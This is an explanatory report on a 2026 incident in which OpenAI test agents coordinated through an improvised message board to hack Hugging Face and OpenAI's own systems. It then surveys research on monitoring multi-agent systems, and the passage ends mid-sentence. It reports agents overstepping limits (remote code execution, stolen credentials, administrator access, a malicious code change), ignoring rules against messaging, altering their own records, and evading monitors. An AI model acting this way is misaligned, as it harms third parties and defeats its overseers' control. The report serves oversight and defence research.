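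The organiser was a later agent with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. Using notes passed on by the founder, it set hundreds of agents to work on several lines of research. It sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often delegated in turn. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. Because the sample is small, the true share could be between about 17% and 48%. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators' analysis model identified eleven as the most important.

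All eleven coordinators had stopped running by early July 12, when a large share of the board's agents shut down at once for reasons the investigators could not determine. Activity against Hugging Face then fell steeply. This does not establish that removing a few coordinators can break up such a group, because the shutdown also removed many ordinary members and the attack had by then produced nothing useful about the scoring.

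The agents also passed on warnings. When one volunteered for a risky experiment and never reported back, others posted that nobody should repeat it, and the group became more careful. But their safeguards were uneven. Agents sometimes announced a plan and invited objections, but one allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply before taking a high-stakes step.

### The agents that refused

Some agents read the board and left. One reasoned, "Current board shows people gaining HF worker RCE, clearly unethical. We won't." RCE, or remote code execution, is the ability to run one's own commands on someone else's machine. Others stayed and argued. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, raised the ethical problem itself, and asked for consent or a veto. Another agent told it not to send the email. OpenAI also describes agents that took destructive action to stop a transfer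 of private data.

Neither investigation gives a total for refusals, but they were evidently uncommon. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that their actions were out of bounds, but this very rarely changed what they did. A few refusals could do little because an agent that declines to pass on a message stops it in a chain, but not on a shared board, where every other reader still has it. OpenAI's accounts describe agents leaving, objecting and obstructing, but mention none that reported the attack to a person.

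### The signals OpenAI had

The first warning came more than six weeks before the breach. In mid-May, during training, agents started leaving each other notes on the same software service, at first to ask for a missing file. Late that month, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using this earlier message board, as well as cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. The activity continued. OpenAI does not say whom the team told, but the leaders who handled the next serious incident, in early July, did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered.

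On June 27, a security tool flagged an agent scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the software service as an improvised message board and as a route into the network. This was the best opportunity to stop them, since people had both the alarm and a correct explanation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but scanning a network may have looked like normal behaviour in a hacking test.

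The agents then overloaded the service, which went down late on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the hole the agents had used and built a fresh copy, which also erased the board. This interrupted the activity, but OpenAI had treated the matter as a security flaw in one service. It left in place the impossible tasks, the shared service and a model that had trained during the weeks when the earlier board was in use.

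OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet early on July 8, and by that evening they had a new board. The messages had been erased, but the model still had whatever it had learned about sending them.

None of OpenAI's alarms led it to intervene during the attack. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an OpenAI security tool reported unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's research systems, which the agents had gone back to attacking. Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later, and in the meantime the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. The alert led staff to end the activity eight days after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not connect the activity on its own systems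 to that break-in until July 20.

OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals, and it has since adopted stricter rules for pausing runs. At the time, it used models to read the chains of thought of many agents in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not those of the agents in these evaluations. The company says the monitor it had by late August would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

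The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face a little over two days after the new board was created, so a page when it appeared would have left people time to act. However, OpenAI tuned its review to find behaviour it already knew about, and it did not report in either of its two accounts how many false alarms the monitor would have raised on other hacking tests. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff had an accurate alarm but let the run continue.

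OpenAI had also switched off other protections to measure what the models could do without them. In preliminary tests after the incident, it found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. This suggests the behaviour depended heavily on the test conditions.

### How far to trust the investigations

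Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and a copy of the main board. They estimated that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages on the board. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered part of their own record, though all the cases the team found were small and obvious tests. The team took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

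OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The limits on scope that OpenAI and the investigators agreed to matter more. The report covers only June 26 to July 13 and leaves out how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI handled its own inquiry. The account of the missed signals and the evidence about training therefore rely mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

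The investigators also had far too much material to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the agents on the board. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first analysis agent failed to make clear that the change was malicious. A second suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate deception, but they are not confident that they would have caught it.

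Public criticism began well before these reports. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described pressure on the company three days after its first announcement, when its president, Greg Brockman, was avoiding journalists' questions by saying the inquiry was still under way. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the announcement was more public relations than an admission of fault. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. The August reports answered many of the factual questions, including how the agents had justified what they did, but thirty quotations are too few for other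 researchers to check the analysis.

Wijk and colleagues consider the exercise very valuable and an excellent precedent for outside investigations. They praise OpenAI for bringing them in early and for sharing more data when they asked. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

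### What experiments add

Investigators can reconstruct what the agents did, but they can't rerun the events of July without the impossible tasks or without the board. Three later studies changed one thing at a time in much simpler settings.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested how the coordination began. They ran 70 agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, each in its own container (a separate software environment). Half could not finish their task because the key they needed had gone to another agent by mistake. One line in a configuration file mentioned a message board, which nobody had told the agents to use. All 35 agents without a key read other agents' posts, and 11 posted a request for the key, the first about a minute after the run began. In a control run, the line instead mentioned a read-only copy of some files,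 and none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still there.

This isolates the effect of pointing agents to a channel. Need also appears to matter, because none of the 233 agents that held keys across the study's runs ever opened the board. As a result, no keys were shared, and the experiment reproduced the call for help but not the collaboration that followed in July. Wang and colleagues' statistical test treats the agents as independent, but they could read one another's posts, so one early request may have prompted several others. The evidence is therefore somewhat weaker than the number of agents suggests.

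In another run, the researchers told the agents not to message other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key messaged them anyway. It is unknown whether the rule reduced messaging, because this run also had 100 agents and an extra sentence about scoring.

In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) divided the incident into four steps: misusing shared infrastructure, asking other agents for help, sharing discoveries, and using a shared discovery to reach outside systems. They built an environment for each step and ran a single live agent in it 64 times, with simulated peers where the step required them. The first and last steps were easy to reproduce. GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, tried to get around the internet restrictions in all 64 runs of the first step. It expressed reservations about hacking in only two runs, and carried on in both, but it objected to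 making up missing data in 47.

Asking for help was much rarer in all the models tested, but it became far more common when the researchers added one sentence to the prompt telling the agent that it had been trained to collaborate with other agents. This isolates the effect of an instruction, and it fits OpenAI's suspicion that training agents to work together contributed to the incident. The models also differed in how often they reasoned about the other agents. In the third step, GLM 5.2 did so 2% of the time, while GLM 5.3 did so 92% of the time and often then shared what it had found.

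Because the peers were simulated, the study shows how one agent responds to a board already in use, but not whether the behaviour would spread through a group. The researchers also wrote the notes the agent found there, some of which implied that others were succeeding at similar tasks. They say the rate of asking for help depends strongly on such notes, and they don't know what the real notes contained.

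The influence of the messages themselves is the subject of Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*. The method is to delete messages from an agent's context and measure how its decision changes. Let $h(S)$ be the model's support for a forbidden action when it sees the set of messages $S$, measured as the log-odds of that action against the permitted one. If $M$ is the whole conversation, then for each message $i$

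$$\text{necessity}_i = h(M) - h(M \setminus \{i\}), \qquad \text{sufficiency}_i = h(\{i\}) - h(\varnothing).$$

A message's necessity is how much support for a decision disappears when that message is removed, and its sufficiency is how much support it provides alone. Suppose two agents each report that maintenance requires the audit log to be off, and either report would persuade a third agent to switch it off. Both messages have high sufficiency, but their necessity is close to zero because deleting one leaves the other. Someone who removed the messages one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, so the method also searches for the smallest group of messages whose removal changes the decision.

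Chidichimo first tried this on 1,670 constructed conversations that led a model towards a violation, which it committed in 93% of them. Removing the selected group of messages cut the rate to 6%. Removing only the single most necessary message cut it to 45%, and removing the same number of messages at random cut it to 88%. The gap between removing the group and removing the single message was widest when any one of three messages was enough to cause the violation. In those conversations, the rate was 10% after removing the group and 99% after removing the most necessary message.

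The second test used messages that the agents had written themselves. They were preparing a software release under a rule to keep audit logging on, and they switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. Chidichimo could analyse 485 of these. Removing the selected messages lowered the violation rate from 98% to 9% and raised the rate of correct decisions about whether to release the software from 20% to 79%. In 61% of the cases, several messages each gave enough support for the violation on their own. Agents broke the rule in 40% of decisions when they had an incentive to do so, compared with 13% under neutral conditions and 10% under pressure.

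These are the most direct experiments on whether messages cause misconduct, since they change the messages but not the model or its instructions. The starting rates are high because Chidichimo selected cases in which the messages had already increased support for the violation. In a second simulated task, about approving customer requests, the agents never broke the rule in 1,800 decisions. The constructed conversations had at most 50 messages, and the method worked less well on the longer ones, so it is far from able to find the decisive posts among the 70,000 on OpenAI's board. Deleting messages can also undo good decisions. In recorded games of Among Us, in which players try to identify hidden impostors, it reduced correct votes against an impostor from 92% to 54%.

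None of the three studies could test the effect of training on the research model itself. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model, and even Wijk and colleagues could not run it. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised messages became more frequent as training went on, but much else about a model also changes during training. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model, only one of them on tasks that reward collaboration, and then give both the same impossible tasks and the same shared service.

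## What can monitors watch, and how well do they detect and trace failures?

A monitor can only detect a failure that shows up in the data it receives. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' chains of thought clearly showed their plans, but no monitor was reading them. Other failures do not show up in any single agent's record. In the payment system, the forged invoice looks normal to someone who follows one worker, and looks suspicious only when compared with the company's list of suppliers' bank accounts. Researchers have therefore built monitors for single steps, handoffs between agents, the interaction graph, statistics of a whole group and the models' internal activity.

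### How to read the scores

A monitor's detection rate is the share of bad runs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good runs it flags. How far people can trust an alarm depends on both rates and on how common failures are. Suppose the payment system handles 10,000 batches of invoices a month and 100 of them go wrong. A monitor with a detection rate of 79% and a false-alarm rate of 5% raises 79 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about six in seven alarms are false. If half of the batches went wrong, 94% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Researchers often test monitors on collections in which at least half of the runs are failures, which makes alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in a company where failures are rare.

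Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC means that a monitor ranks runs well, but an operator still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm, usually before seeing many real failures. If that score is poorly chosen, even a monitor with a high AUROC can miss many failures or raise many false alarms.

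### A verdict after every step

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small model to check a team of agents while the team works. After every step, the monitor receives a record of which agents have acted, what they did and what they produced. It then either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names a step and an agent. It has no access to later steps or the final result.

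The monitor looks for the decisive error, the earliest step at which a correction would still have allowed the team to succeed. The researchers trained it on pairs of almost identical records, one that stopped just before the error, where the monitor should let the team continue, and one that included the error, where it should raise an alarm. A second round of training rewarded the monitor for naming the agent that made the error and a step at or near the point where the error occurred.

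The records came from about 2,300 runs on mathematics, programming and open-ended research tasks. Some contained natural errors, which a panel of models had located. For others, the researchers planted an error in a successful run and kept the altered run if the team then failed. On runs held back from training, the monitor identified the exact step where the error occurred in 59.5% of failures and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of good runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger general-purpose model with no special training for the task, found the exact step almost as often (54%) but raised false alarms in 43% of good runs.

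An alarm raised as soon as an agent makes an error would leave time to stop the next agent from using it. In the failures it detected, the monitor misplaced the error by an average of 0.6 steps. On a measure that penalises both missed and misplaced errors, it scored 77 out of 100 on mathematics and 79 on programming, but only 49 on research tasks. In one research run, a search agent returned the wrong town at the third step and a manager agent used it in the answer. The monitor identified the right agent but placed the error two steps too late, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised no alarm.

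These results concern mistakes more than misconduct. Zhang and colleagues call a run safe if it succeeds without an error that would have changed the outcome, so an agent that reaches the right answer with a stolen password could count as safe. Checking every step also takes a lot of computation, because the monitor rereads a longer record each time. For a run of 50 steps, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 steps' worth of text, unless it can reuse its earlier work.

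### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought can reveal what an agent intends before it acts, and whether it knows that the action is forbidden. But several agents can cause harm together without any of them having a suspicious thought. When the payment worker pays the thief, it may have reasoned only that the table lists this account, and the invoice worker may have reasoned only that the invoice gives a new account number, both of which are true.

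Models' visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how they solve problems. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In another test, the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, and recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

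The institute asked the models to do these things, so the results measure what models can do, not how often they hide their reasoning unprompted. The results still make a clean chain of thought weaker evidence of good conduct. But the institute also found that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning, so developers would lose a lot if it disappeared.

Reading all of the agents' reasoning takes a lot of computing power, especially for a group as large as the one OpenAI set to work on Navier–Stokes. A company that rents its models may not receive the full reasoning. Developers have it, but their monitoring can miss some agents. In October 2026, outside testers from METR reported gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

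### Checking what agents pass to each other

A monitor can also sit between two agents and check what one passes to the other. If that is structured data, such as a supplier's name and an amount, ordinary code can check it without a language model. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a commercial product of this kind, and Elina works for the company that makes it.

The customer first writes a contract, a set of fixed rules for the workflow. The rules might list the required fields, set a spending limit or require a customer's identity to stay the same. At each handoff, the program compares the data with the contract and with earlier handoffs, and it always reaches the same verdict for the same data and rules. If it finds a violation, it can record it and let the work continue, or stop the chain before the next agent receives the data.

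A rule that every bank account must match the company's own supplier register would stop the forged invoice at the first handoff, but a false statement that breaks no rule will always get through.

Elina tested the product on six simulated workflows, including invoicing, hospital triage and insurance claims. Each had 6 to 15 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, with errors planted in the data. The product had permission to stop the work in 174 of the 522 trials, and it did so 94 times. It stopped the planted error in 45 cases and a real, unplanted error in 13. One halt was a justified request for help. The other 35 (37%) were false alarms, so the product wrongly stopped a fifth of the runs it could stop.

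Ordinary software faults caused the false alarms. In 22 cases, settings left over from earlier trials had made the checks too strict. Eight times, the program treated a correct empty answer as missing information, for example when a patient had no allergies. Four times, it compared a correctly refused insurance claim with the amount due on an approved one. Once, it read transaction counts as tax rates. A faulty fixed rule produces the same error every time, but it is easier to find and repair than a model's misjudgement.

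The first version of the paper reported better results with the monitor in all six workflows, but it missed these faults because its scoring gave credit for many of the false alarms. Elina then reviewed every halt by hand and withdrew the claim. Among runs that finished or stopped for a real error, results improved by 8% to 29% in five workflows and barely changed in the sixth. But if each false alarm counts as failed work, the agents did worse with the monitor than without it in four of the six. The developers later fixed the faults but tested the repairs only by replaying saved outputs. Other tests of monitors need the same scrutiny, because a score that counts every halt as a caught error rewards a monitor for stopping good work.

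Most messages between agents are free text, which code of this kind can't interpret. Language models can, and how much of the conversation they read makes a large difference. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for attacks spreading through teams of agents built with AutoGen, a popular framework. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, a model that read one turn at a time caught 41% of attacks, and one that read the last ten turns caught 61%. A model that read the whole record caught 71%, but only after the run was over.

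### Following influence through the interaction graph

Venkatesh and colleagues built their own monitor, CASPIAN, to detect attacks by how influence moves between agents. It draws on four channels: messages, shared memory, the results of tools and the execution of actions. The program starts with a list of which agents could affect which others. After each turn, it estimates the influence of agent *i* on agent *j* through each channel *c*:

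$$a_{ij}^{(c)}(t) = I\bigl(u_i(t);\, v_j(t) \,\big|\, h_j(t-1)\bigr).$$

Here $u_i$ summarises what agent *i* did, $v_j$ summarises how agent *j* behaved, and $h_j$ is a running summary of *j*'s past. The conditional mutual information $I$ measures how much *i*'s activity helps predict *j*'s behaviour beyond what *j*'s past alone predicts.

The program combines these estimates into a matrix and calculates its two largest singular values, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which measure the strength of the two strongest patterns of influence among the agents. The spectral gap, $g = 1 - \lambda_2/\lambda_1$, is large when one pattern dominates, which Venkatesh and colleagues found to be normal in healthy teamwork. During a cascade, the total influence grows while the gap shrinks, because influence circulates through several patterns that reinforce one another.

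When the program detects this combination, it raises an alarm immediately if a strong enough path runs through the graph and either the pattern has changed abruptly or influence has spread across several channels. Otherwise it keeps monitoring for about $1/g$ turns. For example, if $\lambda_1$ is 1 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.75, the gap $g$ is 0.25 and the program monitors for four turns. It raises the alarm if the warning signs are present for at least half of that time and an abrupt change or a spread across channels occurs during it.

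The test used 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, and ran each in four frameworks with agents that used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, CASPIAN caught 79% of the attacks. It caught 74% within five turns of their start. When it could use only messages, detection fell to 61%, so the other channels held much of the evidence. Monitoring added less than 1% to the running time.

The monitor is causal only in the sense that it checks whether one worker's activity helps to predict another's. If the invoice worker and the payment worker both speed up at the end of the month, one's activity may help to predict the other's even though neither influences the other. The 5% false-alarm rate comes from 676 harmless runs in simulated settings, so it is based on only about 34 false alarms. A real company's busy periods may look quite different.

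CASPIAN also needs detailed logs of all four channels, and Venkatesh and colleagues expect it to do worse when some are missing. They did not test it against attackers who know how it works and try to avoid it. It also measures influence only through the links on an initial list of possible links. A list based on OpenAI's design for its July tests would have left out the links through the shared software service, so the monitor would not have measured the influence that passed through them.

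Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-Evolution*, look instead at the shape of the conversation. In each round, their program links agents whose messages have similar content, giving less weight to messages that a language model finds implausible. It then calculates the curvature of each link:

$$\kappa_{ij} = 1 - \frac{W_1(m_i, m_j)}{d(i,j)}.$$

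The distance $d(i,j)$ is the length of the shortest path between the two agents. The term $W_1(m_i, m_j)$ is the average distance between one agent's neighbours and the other's, after matching them up as closely as possible. If two agents are one link apart and have exactly the same neighbours, $W_1$ is 0 and the curvature is 1. This can be a sign of an echo chamber, where agents keep repeating the same information to each other. If the agents are one link apart but every neighbour of one is three links from every neighbour of the other, $W_1$ is 3 and the curvature is −2. The link between them is a bottleneck that a lot of information depends on.

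Neither shape is a problem in itself, since a productive brainstorm can look like an echo chamber. The program therefore learns from healthy runs how the messages and the curvature normally change together. It predicts both for the next round and raises an alarm if the prediction is too far off. In healthy periods of close teamwork, the full method gave false alarms 7% of the time, compared with 32% for curvature alone.

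Luo and colleagues tested the method on about 2,000 normal and 2,000 risky runs, each with 12 to 15 simulated agents. The method's AUROC was 0.88 for attacks and 0.83 for natural failures, which they caused by limiting agents' memory, delaying replies or overloading roles. A monitor that used only message content scored 0.71 and 0.62. The method gave an average warning of 10.2 rounds for attacks and 3.4 for natural failures, compared with 5.8 and 0.4 for the content monitor.

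The long warning for attacks partly reflects how the researchers built them. They kept openly harmful content out of the early messages and measured the warning time up to the first openly harmful one, which favors monitors that look at structure. The warning times also leave out alarms that came before the planted problem, so those alarms don't count against an over-sensitive monitor. The paper reports no openly harmful messages in the natural failures, so it is unclear what the 3.4 rounds refer to. The results may also not carry over to a large group, because fifteen agents have only 105 possible pairs, while the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board had about 719,000.

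### Detecting coordination that nobody planned

Agents can also coordinate without sending any messages, for example by reacting to the same signal in complementary ways. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, developed a statistical test for this. It compares how well the group's overall result predicts its own next value with how well the individual agents' actions predict it:

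$$S = I(V_t;\, V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t};\, V_{t+1}).$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's result in round *t*, $X_{k,t}$ is agent *k*'s action in that round, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another. A positive score means the whole group shows a pattern that the separate agents do not.

Suppose two payment workers each choose between two banks, seemingly at random, but alternate between using the same bank in one round and different banks in the next. Each worker's choices alone predict nothing, but whether the two match is perfectly predictable. The score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer. An auditor who checked each worker separately would find nothing unusual.

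In the experiment, ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many others there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total swung back and forth, so the group did better when agents reacted differently. Riedl ran 600 groups and compared their scores with scores from data shuffled to remove any coordination between agents.

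Only about 3.5% of the groups had a result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, which is no more than a well-calibrated test would flag if no group coordinated. The combined results of all the groups, however, gave overwhelming evidence of coordination. The test can therefore help a researcher decide whether a type of group tends to coordinate, but an alarm about one group would be only weak evidence that the group coordinated.

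Riedl also gave the agents in some groups distinct personalities and told them to think about what the others might do. Agents in these groups carried more information about the group's next result, but the groups did not succeed significantly more often. A monitor that tracked only success would have missed the change. A later paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), draws on these results to argue that researchers should run such tests before describing a group as more than the sum of its parts. Riedl's test does not distinguish harmful coordination from useful teamwork. It also needs many rounds of data and a single number for the group's result, and Riedl tried it on only one task.

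A developer with access to the models can instead monitor their activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' activations during 50 staged committee decisions with four agents. They staged each decision in two versions, one with all the agents honest and one with some secretly instructed to steer the vote. They then used the recordings to train a probe, a simple formula that scores how closely an agent's activations resemble a colluder's.

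The next step is to combine the four scores. One rule takes the highest. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(s_{[1]} + s_{[2]}\bigr) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(s_{[3]} + s_{[4]}\bigr).$$

Scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.0 give 1.8, which suggests that two agents are colluding against the others. Four scores of 1.0 give 0. This avoids a false alarm when an unfamiliar task raises every agent's score, but it would also miss collusion among all four.

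Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on 40 runs of a card game. In half of the runs, agents colluded in ways that were not apparent from the transcript. For each of four open-weight models, the best combination rule had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which read the transcripts after seeing a few examples from the committee task, caught 11 of the 20 colluding runs. This comparison somewhat overstates the probes' advantage, because different rules did best on different tasks and an operator has to pick one in advance.

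The probes were trained on agents that had been told to collude. They worked only partly in settings where agents began to collude on their own, which is where a developer would need them most. In one such setting, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 cases. Rose and colleagues also cite a later study in which colluding agents knew about the monitoring. The probes still ranked most runs correctly, but detection at a fixed alarm threshold could fall sharply. A company that rents a closed model cannot use this method because it has no access to the model's activations.

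Monitoring a group for a long time creates another statistical problem, because every check is a new chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Rose and colleagues describe a monitor that limits this risk. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it in each round by a factor that depends on the new data and must average no more than 1 when no agents are colluding. It raises an alarm when the score reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha$ = 5%. If no agents are colluding, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, however long the monitoring lasts. However, the monitor usually needs more rounds to detect real collusion.

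### Tracing a failure to its source

The agent where an error becomes visible is often just the last one to pass it on. Suppose the company has paid the misread bill, 7,400 euros instead of 1,400. The finance manager opens the logs and finds the wrong amount in the payment worker's draft, but the invoice worker made the mistake, so replacing the payment worker would not fix the problem.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a standard test for tracing failures, called Who&When. A method receives the log of a failed run and has to identify the responsible agent and the step of the decisive error. The test has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people labelled the correct answers (*FALAT*, 2026). The best accuracies in the original paper were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Identifying the agent is easier because a method can pick the wrong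 step but still pick one by the right agent (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026).

Better models alone have not solved the problem of finding which step caused a failure. *ReCast* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judge each step in turn, and the model identified the right step in 16% to 32% of cases across Who&When and a similar test. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did better by first working out which steps depend on which.

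DeFA uses a language model to draw a graph of the run, with an arrow wherever a later step uses something from an earlier one. It marks steps that may break the task's requirements, then traces where each suspected error came from and which later steps relied on, amplified or corrected it. Finally, it checks whether each suspected error had a correct alternative available at that point that would have prevented the failure.

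In one case, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists, and it answered five instead of six. The table retrieved at step 12 was correct and listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, an agent left that film out and included the one below it, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA followed the arrows from step 12 to 16 to 19 and identified step 16 as the source of the error, which matched the human label.

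Deng and colleagues ran DeFA and the three methods from 2025 on the same underlying model, GLM-5.2. They also used 300 runs from a newer test, Who&When Pro, in which researchers planted the errors. The table shows how often each method found the exact step of the error or came within three steps of it.

| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within three | Planted errors, exact step | Planted errors, within three |
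|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
| Judge each step in turn | 27.2% | 60.9% | 69.0% | 87.7% |
| Repeatedly halve the log | 31.5% | 60.9% | 64.3% | 91.7% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% | 95.3% |

DeFA identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When runs and in 85.4% of the planted-error runs that qualified for that measure. These are the highest scores in the comparison, but DeFA still identified the wrong step in almost half of the Who&When runs.

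The simplest method was almost four times as accurate on planted errors as on Who&When. A planted error is probably easier to spot because it is a sudden change to a run that was going well, unlike a natural error that grows out of a series of doubtful choices. The tests also differ in other ways, including their tasks and systems, so planting may not explain the whole gap. Test files can also reveal where the errors were planted, and *BLADE* (2026) had to remove this information before it could make a fair comparison. The high scores for detecting planted attacks may therefore overestimate how well monitors would detect a company's own failures.

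DeFA's advantage also shrinks if a person only needs to know roughly where to look. Reading the whole log at once came within three steps of the correct step in 68.5% of the Who&When runs, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the underlying model it did slightly better than DeFA (72.8% against 69.0%). The cheaper method may be good enough for a finance manager who will read the surrounding steps anyway. Exact answers matter more when software uses them automatically. In another experiment, Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to revise an agent's written instructions, which raised its accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points compared with the same process without the diagnoses.

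Who&When is also dated. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that the agents in Who&When ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer agents may make errors that are harder to recognise.

An investigator can also start tracing while a failure is still spreading. When CASPIAN detected an attack, it correctly identified the agent where the attack began in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the framework and the set of attacks. It also looks for the agent that amplified the attack most and the one that relayed it to the rest, but it identified all three correctly in only 33% to 51% of cases. An investigator could use the first result to decide which agent to isolate, but the full account of how the attack spread would often be wrong.

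All of these methods assume that a failure has a source they can find in the log. This is true of the misread bill but not of every failure. If the invoice worker misreads the amount and the orchestrator also sends the money to the wrong supplier, correcting either error alone still leaves the payment wrong. The forged invoice is even harder to trace, because a search for the earliest step that could have prevented the loss would probably end at the invoice worker, which copied the document correctly. Comparing the invoice with the supplier register would have prevented the theft, but the company never built that check, so the log has no entry for it.

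## Do several different overseers catch more than one?

Suppose a company runs three monitors, and each misses 20% of failures. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same failure 0.2³ of the time, or 0.8%. Suppose instead that the monitors share a weakness, such as an inability to read faint scans, that makes them all miss the same 10% of failures. Each monitor still misses 20% overall if it independently misses one in nine of the rest, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. All three then miss 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ of failures, or about 10.1%. Testing each monitor alone would show the same 20% miss rate in both situations, but with the shared weakness, all three miss nearly thirteen times as many failures.

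Three monitors still miss only half as many failures as one. They also raise more false alarms, and the number depends on the voting rule. The table assumes each monitor flags 5% of good runs, independently of the others.

| The company acts on | False alarms | Missed failures, independent misses | Missed failures, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm of a single monitor | 5% | 20% | 20% |
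| Any one alarm out of three | 14.3% | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| At least two alarms out of three | 0.7% | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| Three alarms out of three | 0.01% | 48.8% | 36.8% |

Requiring a second alarm removes nearly all the false alarms. If the misses are independent, it also raises the share of missed failures from 0.8% to 10.4%. With the shared weakness, the share rises only from 10.1% to 13.1%, because most of the failures that get through are ones that none of the monitors can detect. A company that wrongly assumes independence may therefore tolerate many false alarms for protection it doesn't have.

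### Why separate overseers fail together

Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The full benefit depends on the versions failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 and found that their versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Later work by the same team traced most of these joint failures to a small number of fault types, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the joint failures to programmers interpreting an ambiguous specification the same way, using common design strategies and reasoning similarly.

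Programmers can fail together in this way without copying from one another. Eckhardt and Lee explained why with a simple model, in which some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input $x$. Two programmers working separately both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the rate of joint failure is

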